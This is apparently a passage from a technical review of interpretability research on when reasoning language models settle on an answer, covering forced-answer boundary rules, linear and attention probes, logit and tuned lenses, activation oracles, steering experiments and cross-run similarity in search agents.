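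The first filter removes questions that the model could answer from the start, where commitment comes earliest. It also removes every case in which reasoning turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Ballon and colleagues, who kept such questions, found that this happened on 7% to 11% of GPQA Diamond questions. The second filter, as stated, requires the model to finish with a probability of at least 0.5 on the correct answer, so almost all the remaining traces end in that answer. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a model settles on a mistake, which Zhang and colleagues' design could at least detect.

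The second filter also ensures that confidence rises somewhere, but even without it, the rule would find a largest increase in every trace. If confidence climbed from 0.1 to 0.9 in 80 nearly equal steps, the rule would still select one of them as the boundary. Finding a boundary in every trace is therefore no evidence that models commit suddenly. The evidence for sudden commitment is the ratio of 4.6, since a smooth climb would give a ratio close to 1.

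Ballon and colleagues cut each trace at every tenth of its length and report that the average probability of the eventual answer rises gradually. Single traces could still commit suddenly, because if ten traces each jump once, at ten different points, their average also rises gradually.

Scalena and colleagues also define the confidence $p_i$ in one place as the probability of the model's top-ranked token and in another as the probability of the first token of the eventual answer. Under the first definition, the largest increase in $p_i$ could come from a wrong guess that the model later drops. They did check that, for gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, cutting at the boundary always reproduced the eventual answer.

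### Finding the boundary during generation

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes too much compute for everyday use, so Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the boundary as the model writes. The probe reads the hidden states at the end of the current sentence and recent ones, then classifies the current sentence as belonging to one of three stages, which are no guess yet, an intermediate guess, and the final answer. It predicts whether the answer is final but not what the answer is. The training labels came from forced answers on MATH-500, with the midpoint between $p_0$ and $p_n$ as the threshold for a guess. The probe therefore can't provide independent evidence that forced answers correctly identify when the model commits.

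The probe signalled a boundary after two "final answer" predictions in a row. For gpt-oss-20b on new MATH-500 questions, it detected 92% of boundaries and fired too early in 6% of traces. On the other three benchmarks, which it had not seen in training, it detected 69% to 97% and fired too early in 3% to 20%. For the Gemma model on those three benchmarks, the probe detected 98% to 99% of boundaries, but the median delay was 25% to 36% of the trace.

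If the answer is settled at the boundary, stopping there should not reduce accuracy. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first "final answer" prediction saved 39% of the reasoning tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy of the full traces. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, and stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens. Cutting every trace at a fixed percentage did worse on all four benchmarks, so the probe does detect something about the individual trace. The "up to 55%" saving in the paper's abstract is the highest median for any combination of model and benchmark. The paper's conclusion gives 35%, which matches the result for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500.

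### Largest jump or last change

Other studies date commitment by the last change in the series of forced answers, much as output commitment depends on the last change in the written ones. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, define the last switch as

$$t^* = \max\{i : A_i \ne A_{i+1}\}$$

and set $t^* = -1$ if the answer never changes. The answer is then stable from step $t^* + 1$ onwards.

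Take the egg trace again, in which the model proposes 12, withdraws it in sentence 5 and returns to it in sentence 6. With invented probabilities, its forced answers might look like this:

| After sentence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 24 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Probability of 12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

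The largest jump is at sentence 4, where the probability of 12 rises by 0.50, and the last change is at sentence 6. The largest jump is misleading here because the model would have answered 24 if stopped one sentence later.

If sentences 5 and 6 are removed and the other values stay the same, the largest jump is still at sentence 4, but the last change moves back to sentence 2. There, 12 leads three other options with a probability of only 0.40, so the last change marks a point where the model was far from certain. Zhang and colleagues' definition guards against both errors by requiring a minimum margin as well as no later change, though their stopping test shows that a margin of 2 gives little protection.

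The position of the last answer change is also sensitive to noise. Datta and colleagues forced answers after every sentence in three Qwen3 models and found about three brief flips per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions. In each flip, the answer changed for up to three sentences and then changed back. A single flip near the end moves the measured point of commitment almost to the end of the trace.

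Forcing answers more often tends to make commitment look later. Suppose a model holds the same answer throughout a trace of 100 sentences, but each forced answer has a 2% chance of being wrong by accident. If an answer is forced after every sentence, the last accidental error would fall, on average, about 42 sentences before the end, so the rule would place commitment past the middle of the trace even though the model's answer never changed. With only ten forced answers, there would be an 82% chance of no accidental errors.

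Datta and colleagues reduce the problem by accepting a new answer only after it has lasted for several sentences. After this smoothing, the answer never changed on about half of the multiple-choice questions, so the model gave the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it. The last-change rule clearly dates commitment in these traces to the very beginning. Under Scalena and colleagues' rule, the date would depend on which small fluctuation was largest, and their filters remove these traces when the answer is correct.

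*Drop the Act* (2026) ties commitment to the correct answer, so a trace in which no forced answer is correct counts as uncommitted and has no boundary. This avoids assigning a boundary where none exists, but it also leaves out every trace in which the model settles firmly on a wrong answer.

The last-change rule has become common in work on shortening reasoning traces. *Settle* (2026), which takes its version from Liu and Wang (2025), uses the rule to label where a model should learn to stop reasoning. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) forced Qwen3.5-9B to give an answer after every 2,048 reasoning tokens. On a set of hard problems, 54% of the reasoning tokens came after the point from which every forced answer matched the final one. On a broader set, 64% did. These figures depend on the coarse spacing, which misses any change of answer that is reversed before the next reading.

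Lorup also measured how much the rule depends on hindsight. Stopping each trace at that point would have kept every answer and used 35% to 44% of the tokens, but the point is known only once the trace is complete. The nearest substitute during generation is to stop when three forced answers in a row agree. This lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points, because some answers changed later even after three in a row had agreed, across more than 4,000 tokens.

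## Representational commitment: reading the answer from hidden states

A model may work out a forced answer only in response to the added prompt. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the trace unchanged and reading the hidden states that the model computed while writing it. However, the model may never use an answer that they find in those states.

### Three claims about a readable answer

The claim that a study found an answer in the hidden states can mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence. Let $\hat a_t$ be the answer a readout returns at step $t$, and let $a^*$ be the eventual answer.

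The weakest claim is that the answer is decodable at step $t$, meaning that $\hat a_t$ matches $a^*$ more often than a guess would on runs that weren't used to build the readout.

A stronger claim is that the answer stays decodable until the end of the trace. The earliest step from which this holds is the date of representational commitment:

$$\tau_{\text{rep}} = \min\{t : \hat a_s = a^* \text{ for all } s \ge t\}$$

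The strongest claim is that the decoded content helps produce the output. Researchers test this by changing that content inside the network and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. They also need a control, usually an equally large change in an unrelated direction, because any large enough disturbance can change an answer.

In the egg problem, a readout that returns 12 after sentence 2 matches the eventual answer, but it may reflect only the number of eggs in one box. If it returns 24 after sentence 5, the answer has not stayed decodable, and commitment can't come before sentence 6. Even a readout that returns 12 from sentence 6 onwards may be picking up the 12 in the text, and the model might not use that number when it writes its last line.

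Evidence that a hidden state influences the answer at one moment doesn't establish that the answer can still be read from the hidden states a paragraph later.

### Probes

A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers for each possible answer and picks the highest:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a\,(Wh + b)_a$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, and training sets the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) use probes of this kind to find the values of variables in arithmetic problems.

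A linear probe can detect information that the model has merely copied from the text. It can also compute part of the answer itself. If a hidden state represents "2 + 3" and the training data always pair that expression with 5, the probe can learn to return 5 even if the model hasn't added the numbers.

A difference-of-means probe is simpler. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, average the hidden states of runs that end in "yes", do the same for runs that end in "no", and subtract:

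$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \cos(h, w)$$

The score is high when a new hidden state points along $w$, the direction that separates "yes" runs from "no" runs. This method is less able to learn a calculation of its own, but $w$ includes everything that differs between the two groups on average. If more of the "yes" questions than the "no" questions were about football, $w$ would partly represent football.

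Both probes usually read the hidden state of a single token. This works for Kudo and colleagues because their problems of each type share a layout, so they can train a separate probe for every position. But in ordinary traces, token 400 may fall at the end of a calculation in one run and in the middle of a stock phrase in another. The answer may be readable at only a few tokens, and a probe that reads any other token will miss it.

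Averaging all the hidden states doesn't solve this. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 carry the answer, they make up only 1% of the average. An attention probe instead learns which tokens to weight heavily:

$$\bar h_t = \sum_{s \le t} \frac{e^{q \cdot h_s}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{q \cdot h_r}}\, h_s, \qquad \hat a_t = \arg\max_a\,(W\bar h_t + b)_a$$

The probe learns a vector $q$ in training and uses it to score each token. If the 10 useful tokens score 5 points higher than the other 990, their share of the total weight rises from 1% to about 60%.

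Pooling across tokens makes it harder to show that an answer stays decodable. The hidden states of earlier tokens never change, so an attention probe can still decode an answer from an old token after newer tokens have stopped encoding it. Researchers can check for this by limiting the pool to recent tokens.

### Lenses, transplanted states and oracles

Lenses translate a hidden state into the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and its unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the hidden state $h_\ell$ of layer $\ell$:

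$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens can show tokens that later layers discard. It can also produce nonsense, because middle layers may encode information differently from the final layer, which the unembedding was made to decode.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this difference with a small translation step for each layer:

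$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring $p_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's actual output probabilities. The translator may therefore learn to predict the later layers' usual output, even from information those layers don't use. Like the logit lens, it returns only candidates for the next token.

A more recent variant, the Jacobian lens, replaces the trained translator with a matrix $J_\ell$ that describes how small changes at layer $\ell$ affect the last layer on average. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) uses it to compare successive versions of a model. It interprets the results as describing what a hidden state is disposed to express, not as evidence that the model uses that information.

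Patchscopes, a method from Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), transplants a hidden state into a second run of a model. If $h^{S}_{i,\ell}$ is the state at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ of the source text, the researcher overwrites a state in a target text and lets the run continue:

$$h^{T}_{j,m} \leftarrow f\big(h^{S}_{i,\ell}\big)$$

The function $f$ can leave the state unchanged or adapt it to a different model. The target text might repeat words in a pattern and leave the last one blank, so that the model expresses the transplanted content in words. The remaining layers of the second run can perform computations that the first run never did. For example, if the transplanted state represents "2 + 3", these layers may compute the sum and output 5.

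An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states. The user inserts hidden states, asks "Is the model going to say walk or drive?", and gets a reply in words. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) uses a public oracle without further training. An oracle has all the weaknesses of a transplant, since it can recover nearby text or reason its way to a reply. It may also be biased toward one reply regardless of what the user inserts.

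### Arithmetic: what the model solves before the trace

To get problems that a model could not answer from memory, Kudo and colleagues wrote strings of equations such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", with random letters, digits and signs, and single-digit values throughout. Three worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to lay out its trace. For the problem above, the model copies both equations, writes B = 5, copies the first equation again, replaces B with 5, and writes A = 6. The models solved nearly all the problems, so the correct value was almost always the value the model would write.

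For each variable $v$, Kudo and colleagues looked for the first token $t$ at which a probe on any layer $\ell$ was more than 90% accurate:

$$t^*(v) = \min\{t : \max_\ell \text{acc}(t, \ell, v) > 0.9\}$$

This identifies when a value first becomes decodable. It doesn't require the value to stay decodable, so it doesn't establish when commitment occurs.

The 2024 version of *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues) concluded that models solve one-step subproblems before the trace and do longer calculations during it. The 2026 version finds that models do every necessary calculation during the trace. The table gives the highest probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B at any position in the problem statement.

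| Problem | Value | Calculations needed | Before the trace, earlier version | Before the trace, 2026 version | First above 90% in the 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 99.7% | 50.5% | At "B = 5" |
| | A | 2 | 54.7% | 17.9% | At "A = 6" |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 99.8% | 50.6% | At "C = 3" |
| | B | 2 | 49.0% | 22.6% | At "B = 5" |
| | A | 3 | 25.1% | 18.1% | At "A = 6" |

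The reversal is most likely due to a change in how the researchers separated training problems from test problems. Only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a single-digit result, so each expression would appear many times among 10,000 training problems. In the earlier version, no complete problem appeared twice, but the same expression could appear in both sets. For the 2026 version, Kudo and colleagues kept any expression, such as "1 + 2", from appearing in both, to stop the probe from memorizing results.

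With that change, only values that the problem stated outright, such as "B = 2", passed the 90% threshold before the trace. Every calculated value that the final answer depended on became decodable a few tokens before the model wrote it. Eight other models from the Qwen, Yi, Llama and Mistral families showed the same pattern on the first type of problem in the table.

Some information about the sum may still be present before the trace, or the sum may be there in a form that a linear probe can't extract reliably. In the stricter test, accuracy on unseen expressions was about 50%, and it reached 67% for Qwen2.5-32B. Both figures are well above the 18% to 23% in the table for values that need two or three calculations.

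Some problems also contained an equation that the model didn't need. In the earlier version, probes decoded the value of this unnecessary variable with 99% accuracy before the trace, but with at most 35% accuracy once the trace had begun. A decodable value can therefore become much harder to decode, even if the probe rather than the model did the calculation. When Llama3.2-3B wrote a wrong value, the probe had often returned the correct one earlier, so a correct value can be decodable and still not reach the output.

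Both versions also used activation patching to test whether the hidden states affect the answer. This method replaces hidden states from one problem with those from another and checks whether the output changes to match the second problem. In the earlier version, Kudo and colleagues replaced states at the end of "B = 2 + 4" with states from "B = 2 + 3". The final answer changed in all 2,000 test cases when the model then wrote its own trace, but never when the researchers forced it to continue with the original trace.

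The first result does not establish that the model was using a precomputed sum. The two problems differed in the last number of the equation, and the replaced hidden states were at the point where the model had just read that number. Patching them may have changed the number the model copied into its trace, and the sum could have followed from that. The second result is easier to interpret, because the model's answer followed the written trace even when the earlier hidden states indicated a different answer.

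The 2026 experiments replaced hidden states one equation and four layers at a time while keeping the written text fixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the states over the trace often had a strong effect on the final answer, while replacing those over the problem statement had little effect. Replacing states affected a value only near that value or at the most recent statement of something it depended on. For instance, the "5" in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the states over "B = 5" just before it.

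This supports the strongest claim for hidden states within the trace. But a patch replaces everything in a block of hidden states, including their record of the text, so it doesn't isolate the value the probe decoded. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states carry mixed information.

### Yes-or-no questions: an answer before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues probed hidden states only at the colon after "Let's think step by step", before the model had written anything. They used two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, all instruction-tuned but without special training in long reasoning. The four tasks were yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, the order of objects, socially acceptable behaviour, and whether statements about sports are plausible. They shuffled the two answer options and labelled each run by the meaning of its answer, so the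 probe couldn't succeed by predicting the letter A or B.

Cox and colleagues report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" run scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" run. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives the range across the five models. The last two columns show how often the answer changed when they replaced the trace with dots, or with a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. They tested 50 correctly answered questions per model and task.

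| Task | AUC before the trace | Effect of reasoning on accuracy (points) | Changed without a trace | Changed by a misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10.4 to +11.8 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Social behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.4 to +2.6 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | +7.4 to +11.2 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | −0.2 to +24.2 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

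The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 15 combinations outside logical deduction. Cox and colleagues reported the best layer for each combination and chose it using the test questions, so these figures may be slightly high.

The probes track the model's own answers, including the wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B answered 87.8% of the anachronism questions correctly. A readout that always returned the correct answer would have reached an AUC of about 0.88, but the probe reached 0.999, so it must have scored most of the model's mistakes in line with the wrong answers the model went on to give.

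The logical deduction results fit those of Kudo and colleagues, who make the comparison. A model may immediately recognize an iPhone at the Battle of Iwo Jima as an anachronism, but it has to work out which of three books is leftmost. On the logic task, reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. But a low AUC doesn't always mean that useful reasoning will follow. Gemma 2 2B had the lowest AUC, 0.688, and reasoning did not improve its accuracy. Cox and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so some of those answers may have been due to chance.

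There is therefore good evidence on three of the four tasks that the answer can be decoded before the trace. Cox and colleagues didn't read the hidden states during the trace, so they can't show that the answer stayed decodable throughout. But a near-perfect AUC means that the model's own trace seldom reversed the early answer. On the anachronism task, which has some of the highest AUCs, the model usually kept its early answer through its own trace, but a misleading trace changed it more than half the time, the highest rate among the tasks.

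### Steering the early answer

To test whether the direction $w$ affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the hidden state at every token after the prompt:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \alpha w \quad \text{for all } t > t_0$$

Here $t_0$ is the last token before the trace. Positive values of $\alpha$ push towards "yes" and negative values towards "no". For comparison, the researchers added random vectors of the same length at right angles to $w$. In every model and task, the probe direction changed more answers than the random vectors did.

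The random vectors also changed many answers. In the smaller models the rate levelled off near 50%, as expected if the answer no longer depended on the question and the model was picking between two options at random. The gap between the two kinds of push was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, mainly because random vectors disturbed these larger models less.

The push was also very strong. Since $w$ is the difference between the average "yes" state and the average "no" state, $\alpha = 1$ would move a state from one average to the other. The experiments used values from 2 to 20 and applied the push at every token. They show what a sustained, exaggerated signal can do, but not how much a signal of normal strength contributes to an ordinary answer.

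Some steered models made up facts to support their new answers. In one case, the model had to judge whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi had shot a free throw. Without steering, it began from a true premise and answered correctly. When steered with $\alpha = 8$, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and judged the statement plausible.

Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify the reasoning in runs where steering had produced a wrong answer. They call the error confabulation when a false premise supports the conclusion, and non-entailment when the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. In one example of non-entailment, a steered model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

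The researchers argue that confabulation shows the model could still reason, because it selected premises that fitted the new answer, and that non-entailment shows the answer changing without help from the written reasoning. They classified a sample of 200 runs twice to check consistency. The first classification labelled 47 runs as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment, but the most common result, with 108 runs, was a false premise together with a conclusion that didn't follow. General damage to the model's reasoning could easily produce this combination. The second classification agreed with the first in 81.5% of cases.

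The non-entailment cases have another possible explanation. Cox and colleagues continued the push while the model wrote its final answer, so the push may have just made "yes" or "no" more likely at that moment. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push just before the answer. Until someone does so, the experiment supports only a limited version of the strongest claim, that a direction found before the trace can influence the answer. It doesn't show that the hidden state before the trace normally produces the answer.

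The direction also seems to represent a judgement about the question more than a plan to say "yes" or "no". When Cox and colleagues applied the logit lens to the directions, the top tokens included "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" for social behaviour, though many others had no obvious connection to the task. A judgement like "impossible" is close to an answer, but the model may still have to convert it into "yes" or "no".

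Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on gpt-oss-20b, which does have special training in reasoning. The AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering barely changed the model's answers on any task, including that one. They suggest that the final answer in such models depends more on what the trace contains. Zhang and colleagues also found that steering $\delta$ in Qwen3-4B-Instruct had little effect, although their task and measure were different.

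### A leaning towards the wrong answer

Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Across 210 runs with five system prompts, the model recommended walking 194 times, driving 10 times, and neither 6 times. Letting it reason at length before answering helped only a little, although 9 of the 10 correct recommendations came from those runs.

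Jo then selected 16 runs that recommended walking and 6 that recommended driving, and applied the activation oracle to hidden states from layer 18 of 36. For the hidden states just before the model wrote its recommendation, the oracle output "walk" in 15 of the 22 runs, including 10 of the 16 that ended in "walk" and 5 of the 6 that ended in "drive".

Two controls suggest that the oracle's replies reflected information in the hidden states. On hidden states from unrelated prompts, such as recipes and arithmetic, it replied "walk" in only 4 of 23 usable readings, so it had no general preference for that word. It also wasn't simply repeating the words it was given. In eight readings across the runs, the inserted tokens contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk", and the oracle still replied "walk" in five.

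But the readings didn't distinguish the runs that would end in "walk" from those that would end in "drive", so on this evidence the eventual answer wasn't even decodable. The oracle's reply was "walk" for 63% of the first group and 83% of the second. At most 11 of the 22 replies matched the eventual answer, whereas always guessing "walk" would have matched 16.

The result therefore shows a leaning, not a commitment. The hidden states seem to contain a preference for walking on short trips, whatever the model goes on to recommend. In the five runs where the oracle answered "walk" but the model recommended "drive", the model can't have been committed to walking in the sense used here, because "walk" wasn't its eventual answer. The oracle's answers also changed within runs. In one run that ended in "walk", it answered "walk" halfway to the recommendation, "drive" just before it, and "walk" again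 once the recommendation had begun.

The oracle was unreliable even when the inserted states included the recommendation. The question "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" produced the right reply in 11 of 16 "walk" runs, but an open question about what answer the model was going to give did so in only 2 of those runs. A failed reading may therefore mean only that the researcher asked the wrong question. Jo used one question, one model and one layer, did not try to change the hidden states, and describes the results as preliminary. Unrelated prompts are also a weak baseline, and a closer comparison would use a car wash far enough away that nothing favoured walking.

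### Addition: carries that researchers can read but not control

Dalton studied a calculation whose intermediate values are known exactly. In written addition, each column adds two digits and the carry from the column to its right. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ is the incoming carry, the result digit $y_i$ and the next carry are

$$y_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{a_i + b_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor$$

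The developers of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct have published versions from successive stages of its training. Dalton probed the version from the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and the final version, which has also been through reinforcement learning.

At the last token of the prompt, before the trace began, linear probes could decode the incoming carry only modestly well. Their average accuracy was 71% in the fine-tuned version and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the trace, accuracy had fallen to 57% and 61%, so the carry was no longer clearly decodable.

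The probes could not decode the answer's digits, identifying them correctly about 19% to 23% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Yet on a similar set of two- and four-digit sums, both versions gave the right answer at least 98% of the time with no trace. A probe can therefore fail to find an answer that the model can produce immediately. The probes had at most 192 training problems, which is few for hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The model may also compute each digit only just before writing it.

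Dalton tried to change the carry in three ways:

- He moved a hidden state along the probe's direction $u$ until its carry component matched the average for the opposite carry: $h' = h + (\mu_{1-c} - h^\top u)\,u$. Compared with random directions, this had practically no effect on the model's preference between the two possible answers.
- He trained a method to find a larger part of the hidden state that could be swapped between two problems with opposite carries. The swap produced exactly the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs for the fine-tuned version and 12.5% for the final version.
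- He replaced the hidden states of the eight tokens before the relevant column with those from a problem with the opposite carry. This never produced the complete predicted answer in 64 pairs.

A smaller exploratory test on 15 pairs of natural traces did shift the probability of the target digit in the predicted direction, but it affected the complete answer less. Dalton could decode the carry, but there is little evidence that the model used it in the form he decoded. He notes that the model may spread the carry over many tokens and layers, or encode it in a way that these methods can't isolate.

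Dalton's results seem to contradict those of Cox and colleagues, but the tests were very different. In his first intervention, Dalton moved one hidden state, at one token, just far enough to reach the opposite average. Cox and colleagues moved the hidden states at every token, including those of the answer, by at least twice the distance between the averages. Dalton also required one digit to change and all the others to stay the same, while Cox and colleagues required a switch between two answers, which guessing would produce half the time.

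The decoded information also differed. A judgement that something is implausible almost settles a yes-or-no question, while one carry is a small part of a long sum. Dalton's failures therefore don't refute the steering results, but they show that a successful probe doesn't guarantee a successful intervention, so each new decoded answer needs its own causal test.

Dalton also forced an answer after each unit of the trace, such as a heading or a sentence, on 77 four- and six-digit problems. He counted a run as committed from the first point after which every forced answer was correct. Halfway through the trace, 0% to 19% of runs had committed, depending on the length of the numbers and on which versions wrote the trace and gave the answer. At 80% of the trace, 0% to 44% had committed.

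Accuracy was often high before the trace, fell once the column-by-column work began, and recovered near the end. Interrupting a model mid-sum may make it more likely to give a partial result, so the fall doesn't show that it no longer had the answer. Because Dalton scored against the correct answer, a run that settled firmly on a wrong answer counts as uncommitted. These late dates therefore describe when correct answers become stable under interruption, which may be later than when the eventual answer becomes stable in the hidden states.

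There is better evidence that the model uses the carries it writes down. Dalton prevented the final version from attending to two parts of its trace, the one that produced a carry and the one that applied it. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, but only to 78.6% when he blocked two random parts. Some of the larger drop came from wider disruption, since other digits changed too and more runs failed to finish.

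A trace can also override an answer the model could have given without it. On ten problems, both versions answered correctly with no trace, but the fine-tuned version had written a trace that ended in a wrong answer. When Dalton supplied these traces, the fine-tuned version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the final version on seven. Models in Cox and colleagues' experiments responded to misleading traces in the same way. In both cases, the researchers chose which text the model continued from, so neither result measures how often a model's own reasoning overturns the answer it starts with.

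## Settling measured by similarity across repeated runs

A probe can only find answers that a researcher has listed beforehand, so it is poorly suited to an agent that uses tools, which spends much of a run deciding what to search for. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, use a measure that needs no such list. They give a model the same question several times and check whether the hidden states of the runs have become similar.

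They call this measure representational commitment, but it differs from the commitment that probes date because it never identifies an answer. Cross-run similarity is a clearer name. If $h_i$ is the hidden state of run $i$ at a given step and layer, the similarity of $n$ runs is the average cosine over all pairs:

$$C = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose three runs have the hidden states (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0). The cosines between pairs of runs are 0.96, 0.60 and 0.80, so the similarity, which is their mean, is 0.79. If the states one step later are (3, 4), (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosines are 1, 0.96 and 0.96, and the similarity rises to 0.97.

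Similarity can rise without the runs having settled on anything. At the last token of the prompt, every run has the same text and therefore the same hidden state, so similarity is exactly 1 for every question, including one that the model would answer "yes" in 55 runs and "no" in 45. Low similarity is ambiguous too, since three runs of the egg problem could all reach the same answer, 12, through different calculations.

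### A search agent, ten runs per question

Mehta and Datta's agents follow a pattern called ReAct, in which the model repeatedly writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, and reads the result. Each round is a step. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-70B answered each of 100 questions ten times. The questions came from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents.

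The researchers compared the hidden states at the last token of each step with how much the runs varied in length. They measured this variability as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by its mean. Runs of 4, 5 and 6 steps, for example, have a variability of 0.2.

Ninety-four questions had at least two usable hidden states at step 4. Across these questions, higher similarity went with lower variability (a correlation of −0.35 at layer 40 of 80). Similarity accounted for about 12% of the differences in variability between questions. The association was stronger in most of the replications, which included one on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions.

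| Model | Task | Step | Layer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA | 4 | 40 | −0.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | HotpotQA | 4 | 64 | −0.65 |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B | HotpotQA | 4 | 16 | −0.36 |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B | HotpotQA | 5 | 16 | −0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | StrategyQA | 3 | 72 | −0.83 |

The direction of the association is better established than its size. In all three models, the correlation at step 4 on HotpotQA was negative at every layer above the input embeddings. But the replications are reported at the steps and layers where the association was at or near its strongest, and those steps and layers differ between models and tasks.

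Part of the link may also arise because runs end at different steps. The number of questions with two usable hidden states fell from 94 at step 4 to 65 at step 5, which suggests that many runs were ending around then. A model that is about to finish probably has a different hidden state from one that is about to search again. If so, a mix of finishing and continuing runs at step 4 would produce both low similarity and uneven run lengths, even if every run would reach the same answer.

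### What the similarity comes from

Runs that retrieve the same documents have similar text to process, and this explains much of the result. Mehta and Datta measured how much the retrieved text overlapped across runs in the first three steps. This overlap correlated with variability at −0.63, almost twice as strongly as the hidden states did. Once they controlled for overlap in the full text, the hidden states no longer predicted variability. They propose replaying the same documents in every run while the model's reasoning varies, to separate the effect of retrieval from that of the model's processing.

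On HotpotQA's easy questions, the correlation was between about −0.5 and −0.57 at every layer above the embeddings, but on the hard questions its magnitude was below 0.16 at every layer. The measure was therefore almost useless on hard questions, where a warning that an agent had settled too soon would help most.

Similarity also didn't separate questions the model got right from those it confidently got wrong. It did track the length of the runs and, in a further test, their sequence of actions, but runs can match in both and still end in different answers.

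Mehta and Datta also built a monitor that predicts from a few partial runs whether an agent will behave consistently. It reached an AUC of 0.81 with three runs, but the difficulty of the task depends on how the questions are grouped. For Llama-3.1-70B with all ten runs, similarity at layer 40 had an AUC of 0.93 when the labels came from quintiles of variability, but 0.55 when the questions were split at the median. Similarity therefore seems better at identifying extreme cases than at ranking ordinary ones.

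A prompt experiment gives the clearest evidence that similarity and stable behaviour do not always occur together. Mehta and Datta let the agent complete three steps, then continued the run from that point under three conditions. In the first, they added nothing. In the second, they added an instruction to commit to a specific strategy and not start over. In the third, they added filler of the same length as that instruction, asking the model to carry on as normal.

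| Added text | Similarity at step 4 | Variability of run length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.112 |
| Filler | 0.979 | 0.132 |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | About 0.095 |

The filler made the hidden states more alike, presumably because all the runs contained the same extra paragraph, but if anything it made the runs less even in length. The instruction to commit reduced variability by 28% compared with the filler, but by only 15% compared with no added text, and the 15% reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

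The instruction had no detectable effect on accuracy. Without it, the model was consistently right on 89 of the 100 questions and consistently wrong on four, and it remained consistently wrong on those four when given the instruction. There was little room for improvement, so the experiment is a weak test of whether such an instruction helps or harms accuracy on difficult questions.

Steering the hidden states would test more directly whether they control the agent's consistency. Mehta and Datta tried this on five questions at one layer. Variability fell on two questions and stayed the same or rose slightly on the other three.

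Cross-run similarity can therefore help show that an agent's runs are likely to follow a similar course, at least on easier questions. It can't show when a run commits to an answer. It doesn't show which answer a run favours, and it describes a group of runs at a given step, so it gives no lead for any single run. Finding out whether an answer is settled means checking where the runs end.

### Resampling from one prefix

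Researchers can test whether a model has settled on an answer by sampling many free continuations from one partial trace, or prefix, as in the stability test described earlier. Differences among the continuations' answers show which answers are still possible at that point. Cross-run similarity instead compares runs whose texts have already diverged.

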